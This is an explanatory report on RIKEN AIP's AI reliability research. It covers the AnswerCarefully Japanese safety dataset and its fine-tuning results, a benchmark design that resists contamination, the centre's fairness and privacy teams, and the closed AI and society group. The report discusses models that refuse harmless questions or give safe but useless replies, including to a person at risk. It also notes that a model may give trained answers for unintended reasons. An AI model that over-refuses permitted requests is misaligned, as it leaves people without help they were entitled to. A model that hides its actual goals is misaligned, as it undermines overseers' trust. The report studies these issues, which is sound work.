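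### Risky questions in Japanese

The AnswerCarefully dataset gives such a definition through examples. It pairs risky questions in Japanese with safe reference answers, which developers can use to train or test language models.

The centre's Language Information Access Technology Team, led by Satoshi Sekine, released the first version in April 2024. RIKEN AIP (2024) credited two partners, the company Citadel AI and a study group launched by NII that became the language model consortium LLM-jp. NII's language model centre produced most of version 2, which came out that September. Sekine took a post at NII in 2024, according to the career history in Sekine (2025), *Building Safety on Japanese LLM*, and the project seems to have moved with him. The RIKEN team closed in March 2025.

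Version 1 had 945 question-and-answer pairs and version 2 has 1,800, with 1,464 for training and 336 for testing. Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025), in *AnswerCarefully*, describe five broad areas of risk. (The lead author is Hisami Suzuki of NII, not the theorist Taiji Suzuki.)

| Risk area | What one of the questions asks for |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | Agreement that women are bad drivers |
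| Harm from relationships with chatbots | Marriage to the chatbot |
| Information hazards | The home address of a named receptionist |
| Malicious uses | Well-paid *yami-baito*, shady part-time jobs that may involve crime |
| Misinformation | Advice on how to invest ¥5 million |

The areas divide into 12 types of harm and 56 narrower categories, mostly taken from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset whose questions GPT-4 generated. For AnswerCarefully, people wrote new questions and answers by hand. Nobody told them to write about Japan, but 27 per cent of the data has some culture-specific content, so a translated English dataset would probably have missed a good deal.

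A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. To prevent this, Suzuki and colleagues adapted a five-point scale from Meta that combines safety with usefulness. Answers that score 1 or 2 are unsafe, those that score 3 are safe but useless or badly flawed, and those that score 4 or 5 are acceptable. The reference answer to the *yami-baito* question, for instance, warns about crime and suggests looking for legitimate jobs.

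They then fine-tuned a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters, training it further on example answers. They trained one version only on general data meant to make it useful, and four others on AnswerCarefully as well. Because AnswerCarefully was much smaller than the general data, they repeated it 16 times in the training of two of the four. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 336 test questions and rated the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness.

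| Safety data added | Unsafe answers | Acceptable answers | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| Version 1, once | 35.7% | 53.8% | 3.78 |
| Version 1, 16 copies | 21.8% | 63.0% | 3.68 |
| Version 2, once | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| Version 2, 16 copies | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

Training on fewer than 1,500 examples cut unsafe answers by about two thirds. Repetition mattered a lot, since 16 copies of version 1 reduced unsafe answers more than one copy of version 2, which has almost twice as many training examples. The experiment found no loss of general usefulness on MT-Bench, but that benchmark contains few questions that a cautious model might refuse. A fairer test would use harmless questions that look dangerous. The project's page, NII-LLMC's *AnswerCarefully Dataset*, describes 75 such questions released in February 2026. Some use words with two meanings,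 such as 大麻, which can mean cannabis but is also the name of a railway station in Hokkaido.

The scores also depend on GPT-4's judgement. In a separate check on version 1, its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of three human raters when it was given the reference answers, and 0.51 without them. The human raters' correlations with each other were between 0.67 and 0.70. With the reference answers, GPT-4 was therefore about as consistent with the human raters as they were with each other, though that consistency was only moderate.

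Suzuki and colleagues compared 12 models in use in Japan in August 2024, using human scorers. The models differed widely, although the questions were straightforward and included no tricks for bypassing safety training.

### Who uses the dataset, and what it misses

LLM-jp still trains its own models on AnswerCarefully. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained to reason before answering. For most training data, another AI model wrote both the reasoning and the final answer. For AnswerCarefully, it wrote only the reasoning, and the developers kept the human-written answers. They again repeated the dataset 16 times, but it made up only 0.2 per cent of the fine-tuning text. They also used a related set of safety questions in preference training, and they test their models on the 336 questions.

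The scoring scale has been used more widely than the questions. Noe and colleagues, most of whom work at NII, used it to test five models that take both images and text, including GPT-5 and LLM-jp's own. They compared text-only questions with the same questions asked about a picture. When users asked permission to do something harmful, adding the picture lowered the share of unsafe answers from 10.7 to 7.5 per cent, but it also lowered the share of acceptable answers from 68.9 to 50.3 per cent.

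Noe and colleagues asked models a question about jumping in front of a train. When the question named the train, all the open models, whose weights anyone can download, responded well. When it said only "this" and came with a picture of a train, the same models gave safe but useless replies. A count of unsafe answers would have missed this difference, which matters because a person in danger needs more than a one-word "no". The researchers also found that AI judges still miss many unsafe answers about images, even when given reference answers for comparison.

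The questions themselves have gaps. In *A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation*, Imamura, Ideuchi and Fujita (2026) of NICT, the communications institute, examined the 316 training questions about illegal activities. They did the analysis for a safety project led by Japan's AI Safety Institute. They matched 269 of the questions to a specific law, but judged that 37 described nothing illegal. Only one question involved theft, the most commonly reported crime under Japan's Penal Code, and none involved traffic offences.

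In 244 of the 316 questions, the user clearly knew that the act was illegal, and in only seven did the user have no idea. A model could therefore do well by reacting to how a question sounds. Imamura and colleagues suggest adding more innocent questions, such as one from someone who wants to buy a police uniform and badge for a school festival. Wearing them could break the Minor Offences Act, so a model has to know the law to answer properly.

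Version 3, released in July 2026, adds 300 questions on topics where the accepted view varies by country. Refusing to answer is often the wrong response, so the reference answers give several perspectives, including Japanese ones. NII advises developers to use them for evaluation, not training.

### Publishing a test without its answers

The answers to a published test for language models can end up in the models' training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. In December 2024, NII-LLMC reported that two test questions from the first version of AnswerCarefully had accidentally been included in the training file of the second. Two questions make little difference, but a developer who trains on text from the whole internet may include an entire test without noticing.

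The obvious remedy is to keep the test questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps every scored question private and publishes only examples that were never in the test. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer design, has restricted access, encrypted answers and a further set of questions that nobody outside the project can see. But outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. Testing a company's model over the internet also reveals the questions to that company, as *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private testing, pointed out.

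In 2025 Takashi Ishida, a research scientist at RIKEN AIP, and colleagues proposed a way to publish a test without revealing its true answers. The test's author writes each question so that it has several correct answers, then picks one at random and publishes only that one as the answer. For example, a question might ask the model to calculate 17 × 3 and then add either 1 or 2. Both 52 and 53 are valid answers, but only the one picked at random is marked correct.

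When each question has two correct answers and a coin toss decides which one is published, even a model that makes no mistakes has an expected score of at most 50 per cent. A model trained on the published answers can do better, so a score well above 50 per cent is a sign of contamination.

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on 200 questions. If a perfect model had not seen the answers, its score would vary by luck with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 70 per cent is 20 points, or 5.7 standard deviations, above the 50 per cent ceiling. Luck would produce a score that high less than once in 100 million tries, so the model has almost certainly seen the answers.

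The same arithmetic shows that the method can miss a small amount of memorisation. If an otherwise perfect model has memorised a share *m* of the published answers, its expected score is m + (1 − m)/2, so a score of 70 per cent corresponds to memorising 40 per cent of the answers. If it has memorised only 10 per cent, its expected score is 55 per cent, which is well within the range of chance on 200 questions. With 2,000 questions, the same score would be 4.5 standard deviations above the ceiling.

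Memorisation is harder to detect in weak models. A model that has memorised 40 per cent of the answers but can solve only 40 per cent of the remaining questions would score 52 per cent, with 40 points from memory and 12 from solving questions. Without memorisation it would score only 20 per cent, but 52 per cent is not high enough to reveal this. The method also can't detect a model that learned the *true* answers elsewhere, for example from an ordinary version of the test that the author had published earlier. Such a model can identify both 52 and 53 as correct, but still has to guess which one the test accepts.

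The method also makes honest comparisons less precise. Two models that can solve 80 and 90 per cent of the questions will score about 40 and 45, so the gap between them halves, and luck affects the scores more. If their results are independent, telling them apart with the same confidence takes roughly eight times as many questions. The method therefore suits large tests with questions that are easy to randomise, such as arithmetic. It would be hard to apply to AnswerCarefully, where a good answer is a paragraph of careful advice and it would be unreasonable to choose at random which of two equally good answers counts as correct.

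### The teams working on reliability now

Since the April 2026 reorganisation, four teams in two of the centre's three groups have worked on most of these topics. RIKEN AIP's brochure describes the work of the AI Safety and Reliability Unit, led by Hiromi Arai, more narrowly than the unit's name suggests. The unit works on topics such as privacy and fairness, and draws on machine learning, computer security and the study of how people use computers.

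Jun Sakuma's AI Security and Privacy Team aims to stop private or confidential information from leaking when AI is used in decision-making. Its subject overlaps with that of Arai's unit.

Hitomi Yanaka's Explainable AI Team studies how language models acquire meaning and draw inferences. It also wants AI to give explanations that people find convincing. A convincing explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, so the team needs its research on how models work to check the explanations.

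Yanaka and Arai have already worked together on JBBQ, a 2024 test of social bias in Japanese language models. Each question has three answers, one of which is "unknown". A model that picks the old person or the disabled person when the text gives no reason to is relying on a stereotype.

*LLM-jp* (2024), the consortium's first technical report, shows that JBBQ's 50,856 questions come from only 245 templates. Varying the words and putting the three answers in every possible order produced the full set. More than half of the questions are about age and only 8 per cent are about gender identity, so an average over all the questions would mostly measure bias about age.

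The Uncertainty Quantification Team, led by Futoshi Futami, studies whether a model's confidence in its predictions is justified. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if it rates each of 100 walls as 90 per cent likely to be sound, about 90 of them should be sound. If only 70 are, an inspector who relies on the model will leave too many damaged walls unrepaired, even if the model is more accurate than any other. The team also studies epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could reduce.

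None of the four teams lists models that pursue unintended goals as a research subject. FAT, AnswerCarefully and Ishida's proposal don't address them either; they deal with wrong labels, harmful answers and inflated scores respectively. The centre's closest work is probably its research on preference training. But a model can give the answers people want in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and better use of preference data would not necessarily reveal that.

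## The AI and society group, 2017 to 2026

Arai's unit and Sakuma's team both came from the Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group, which ran from January 2017 to March 2026 alongside the centre's two technical groups. It was the smallest of the three. Sugiyama's January 2024 overview of the centre lists six teams in the group, compared with 17 in the Goal-Oriented Technology group.

### Why a machine learning centre studied law and ethics

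RIKEN AIP's *About AIP* lists five activities, one of which is discussing the ethical codes and legal systems that people will need as AI enters daily life. The ministry's *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センター（AIP）のこれまでの取組について* (MEXT, 2024) similarly asks the centre to clarify the ethics of relations between AI and people, and to examine legal systems that make good use of AI. The wording about legal systems suggests that MEXT saw law partly as a way to get AI into use.

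In *これまでの成果と今後のAIPの在り方について*, Sugiyama (2024) wrote that the group's work included drafting ethics guidelines, setting criteria for fairness and reliability, and proposing new ways to manage personal data. He wanted the centre's research to run continuously from theory, through applications, to society.

Koiti Hasida, the group's director by August 2023, described its mission in *社会における人工知能研究グループの取り組み* (2024) as understanding and improving the relationship between AI and society, and creating the social infrastructure for developing and using AI. He distinguished this mission from building AI.

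### The teams and their leaders

RIKEN AIP's brochures from August 2023, April 2024 and July 2025 show the same six teams and leaders.

| Team | Leader | Main subjects | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Utilization in Society and Legal System | Hiroshi Nakagawa | AI ethics, privacy law, AI agents | Closed |
| Science, Technology and Society | Osamu Sakura | Culture and attitudes to AI, usability | Closed |
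| Decentralized Big Data | Koiti Hasida | Personal data, structured documents | Closed |
| Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis | Takahiro Hoshino | Official statistics, AI and jobs | Not among the closed teams |
| AI Security and Privacy | Jun Sakuma | Attacks on AI, data leaks, fairness | Moved to another group |
| AI Safety and Reliability Unit | Hiromi Arai | Explanations, fairness, online harms | Moved to another group |

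Three other teams had closed earlier. According to RIKEN AIP's *Organization*, Information Law and AI Ethics in Creativity Support both ran from spring 2017 to March 2020, and AI Ethics and Society ran from September 2016 to March 2022. *Organization* doesn't list their leaders or their group, but judging by their names, they very likely belonged to this one. After March 2022, no team at the centre had "ethics" in its name, and only Nakagawa's had "legal". The group's work on ethics and law had therefore begun to shrink well before 2026.

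Much of the remaining work was empirical. Sakuma's team, for example, built a program that held conversations with voice assistant apps to find out what they ask users. Of the 467 Japanese apps that yielded results, 28 collected personal information such as an address or birthday. Only 18 had an adequate privacy policy.

Hoshino's team studied accountants, whose profession had lost applicants after a well-known 2013 forecast that computers would replace most of their work. With the Japanese accountants' association, the team divided a lead auditor's job into ten tasks and had each task rated on how far AI could replace it within ten years. Routine audit procedures scored 71 per cent, and dealing with clients scored 10 per cent. The team also estimated that giving AI some of the assistants' work could raise productivity by about 40 per cent. But the association had an interest in a reassuring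 answer, and the project ended in 2022, before AI agents could do long professional tasks on their own.

### Personal data held by the person

Hasida's Personal Life Repository (PLR) gives people their own copies of the records that schools, hospitals and other organisations normally hold about them. Each person collects these copies in online storage that they control, which can be an ordinary cloud account. The software encrypts the records end to end, so the company that runs the storage can't read them.

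Hasida gives a legal and an economic reason for this design. The law lets people use their own data for private purposes without restriction, so data are most useful when each person holds all of their own data. Users also provide the storage, so the operator pays only to maintain the app, however many people use it.

Saitama Prefecture used PLR in its high schools from autumn 2020 until FY2023. Students entered club activities and other achievements in the app, which shared them with the school administration system through a channel set up for the prefecture's electronic portfolio. Teachers used the entries to write school reports and recommendations.

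The student decided what to enter, but a student who needs a recommendation has little freedom to refuse. Students also lose some control once they share data, because they can't take back what a teacher has already put in a report. Hasida does not explain in either account of the project how users withdraw access or what happens to copies in the school's system.

Hasida's 2024 presentation describes two more trials from 2023, both due to move into regular use. Itami City Hospital gave mothers their obstetric and paediatric records, with health advice from nurses. Arao, a city in Kumamoto Prefecture, digitised its records from pregnancy notification to the check-up at age three.

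The group's final report, Hasida (2026), *社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果*, mentions only Saitama. Neither document reports how many people used PLR, whether it saved teachers time, or whether any data leaked. Several years of use in Saitama show that schools can run such a system, but the claim that it works better than a central database still rests on Hasida's reasoning.

The team did publish figures for another of its ideas, "graph documents", in which writers put their points in boxes and link them. About 100 first-year students at two high schools took a critical thinking test, had five lessons using graph documents, and took the test again. Students who edited the graphs more tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.30. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but keen students may have both edited more and improved more. The team concluded in its presentation that the lessons raised critical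 thinking, but it needed a comparison with similar classes that did not use graphs to support this.

Hasida's larger hope for PLR was "personal AI", an agent that manages one person's data and deals with services on their behalf. He thought companies would then have to compete for users' trust, which would end the business of selling users' attention. He expected personal AI to be widespread within ten years, because agents are convenient and profitable and because European data law would require them to serve the user in this way. The legal argument is doubtful, because European law gives people a right to obtain much of their data but does not generally make a company give up its own copy.

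### Whether an AI agent could have legal status

Nakagawa's team studied who should pay when such an agent causes a loss. The usual answer is that an agent is a tool, so its user is responsible for what it does. Hasida's final report includes Nakagawa's argument for considering something else, which has roughly four steps:

1. If an agent is only a tool, the law must treat whatever the agent knows as known to its user.
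2. Agents are now so complex that users often can't know what their agents know or foresee what they will do.
3. The simple tool rule is therefore doubtful, and refusing agents any legal status just to avoid the problem is a mistake.
4. Governments should test limited forms of status and liability in a controlled setting, such as the special zones that Japan has used since 2003 to try out changes to its rules.

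The argument draws on earlier legal scholarship, including work by Samir Chopra and Laurence White and by Ugo Pagallo. It does not extend to full personhood, which Pagallo also advised against.

Nakagawa distinguishes three arrangements for who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a request and buys an ¥80,000 ticket that nobody can use. If the agent is a plain tool, the user bears the full loss. If it is an insured tool with an excess of ¥10,000, the insurer pays ¥70,000, although it may argue that the user's instructions were vague. Nakagawa concedes that such disputes would be hard to settle. If the agent has partial legal personality and its own assets, it pays from those assets. An agent with more assets would deserve more trust because it could cover larger losses.

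The traditional objection is that an AI system cannot be a legal person because it has no soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Nakagawa answers with a 1992 argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum that if a system behaved in every way as though it had these qualities, nobody would have concrete grounds for denying that it did. That reply is weak here, since an agent can be useful long before it behaves like that. A better reply is that companies are legal persons even though they have no consciousness.

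But the comparison with companies also raises a more serious objection, which Nakagawa's slides don't address. A court can punish a company's directors, but for an agent it could punish only the people behind it, and the agent's legal status would protect them. If an agent with ¥1 million causes ¥5 million of damage, the victim is ¥4 million short, whereas under the tool rule the victim could claim the rest from the user. Somebody also has to provide the agent's money. Compulsory insurance would provide most of the same protection without creating a new kind of legal person, so the second arrangement looks better than the third.

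### Influence on AI principles

Hasida's 2024 presentation credits Nakagawa's team with contributing to several sets of principles:

- the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's ethical guidelines (2017);
- the communications ministry's guidelines on developing AI (2017), which Japan proposed to the OECD, and on using it (2019);
- the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019), which Japan proposed to the G20;
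- *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from the engineering association IEEE.

"Contributing" could mean anything from attending a committee to writing the text. According to the final report, the team wrote parts of the Cabinet Office principles and of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but the report doesn't identify those parts or connect them to any of the team's research. For the other documents, the record shows only that the team participated. The team had existed only since October 2016, so its members probably drew mostly on expertise they already had when they contributed to the 2017 guidelines. A proposal to the OECD or the G20 also doesn't show that either body adopted the team's ideas.

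The evidence is better for less famous documents. Hoshino sat on a Cabinet Secretariat working group on policymaking from January to June 2022, and its final summary mentioned the need for data fusion, his speciality. The government also used his team's methods in official statistics. Its household survey covers fewer than 700 people living alone, so the statistics bureau adds about 2,400 from a separate panel, using weights to correct for the panel being unrepresentative. The Cabinet's monthly economic report uses the resulting figures.

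Sakura's team worked on a model of "quality in use", meaning how well a system serves the people it affects, and the presentation lists the international standard ISO/IEC 25019 as a result. Hasida also reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging what AI systems do, includes his idea of giving users the log data so that they and third parties could help manage the risks. The standard is meant to support the EU's AI Act. Hasida says this makes the practice mandatory, but companies can comply with the Act in other ways.

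All of these claims come from the group itself, but a named standard or a statistical method in use is much easier to check than a general contribution to principles that dozens of people drafted.

### The closure

The decision goes back to the advisory committee's paper of March 2024, *AIP センターの今後の在り方について*. Besides the centre's three current lines of research, the committee named two themes, training and the ethical and social issues of AI. Training got its own section, but the ethical and social issues got only one paragraph, in which the committee asked the centre to address them in the course of its research and to contribute to Japan's AI Safety Institute. When MEXT presented the new groups in June 2026, it repeated the first request almost exactly.

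Neither these documents nor Hasida's final report gives a reason for closing the group. The ten-year project was ending, and five teams outside the group closed at the same time as the three within it, so this was at least partly a general reorganisation. The committee may also have expected the new AI Safety Institute to do some of the work, though it did not say so.

Sugiyama had promised in the July 2025 brochure that the centre would go on addressing fairness, safety, legal systems and governance. RIKEN AIP's activity bulletin for July 2025 to March 2026 has five items under ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI):

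- a lecture by Ueda on AI in earthquake and tsunami research;
- a forum on international standards for safety, health and well-being;
- an award in a research pitch competition;
- an invited talk at an American Heart Association meeting;
- a visit by AI policy officials from seven countries of the Global South.

Judging by their titles, only the forum and the visit have much to do with the heading. But the bulletin leaves out some relevant work, including a lecture Sakura gave in Taiwan in October 2025 on science and technology as cultural identity, and his team's book chapter on animism and robots from the same year. The five items are therefore better evidence of how little prominence the centre gave this work than of how much of it the researchers did.

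### Safety inside technical teams, or in a group of its own

Some fairness problems require mathematical rather than legal expertise. Sakuma and Kazuto Fukuchi, for example, worked out the most accurate predictions that a certain kind of model can make under "demographic parity", which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every social group. Researchers who build models can also address fairness problems while a design is still easy to change, whereas a separate group may see the design too late or have no power to require changes. In 2020, MEXT's evaluators had already asked for more joint work between the centre's groups.

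But mathematics cannot settle whether demographic parity is the right rule. Suppose a court wants to predict reoffending, and 50 of every 100 people in one group will reoffend but only 30 of every 100 in another. A perfect predictor would rate 50 and 30 as high risk, which breaks the rule because the rates differ. Rating 40 in each group satisfies the rule, but the predictor must then miss at least 10 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly flag at least 10 people in the second. Choosing between equal ratings and correct ones is a legal and moral decision, and lawyers and social scientists are better placed than mathematicians to say how each choice would affect people.

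A separate group can also be more independent. Arai and colleagues studied "fairwashing", in which someone explains an unfair model with a simpler one that looks fair. In one demonstration, a model that predicted income relied heavily on gender, but the simpler model made gender look unimportant. The people who built a model have the most to gain from such an explanation, so they shouldn't be the only ones to check it.

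The new structure keeps the technical half of the old group and has no obvious place for the rest. Even Arai's unit, which in 2025 advertised its work with the social sciences and humanities, now describes itself in more technical terms. The old group's record only partly supports bringing it back, since its trials of PLR produced few measured results and its influence on the best-known principles is hard to verify. A small legal and social team working alongside the technical ones would probably have been better than either the old group or the new structure. In June 2026, three months after Nakagawa's team closed, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence called for new rules on copyright, transparency, fairness and liability for harm caused by AI.
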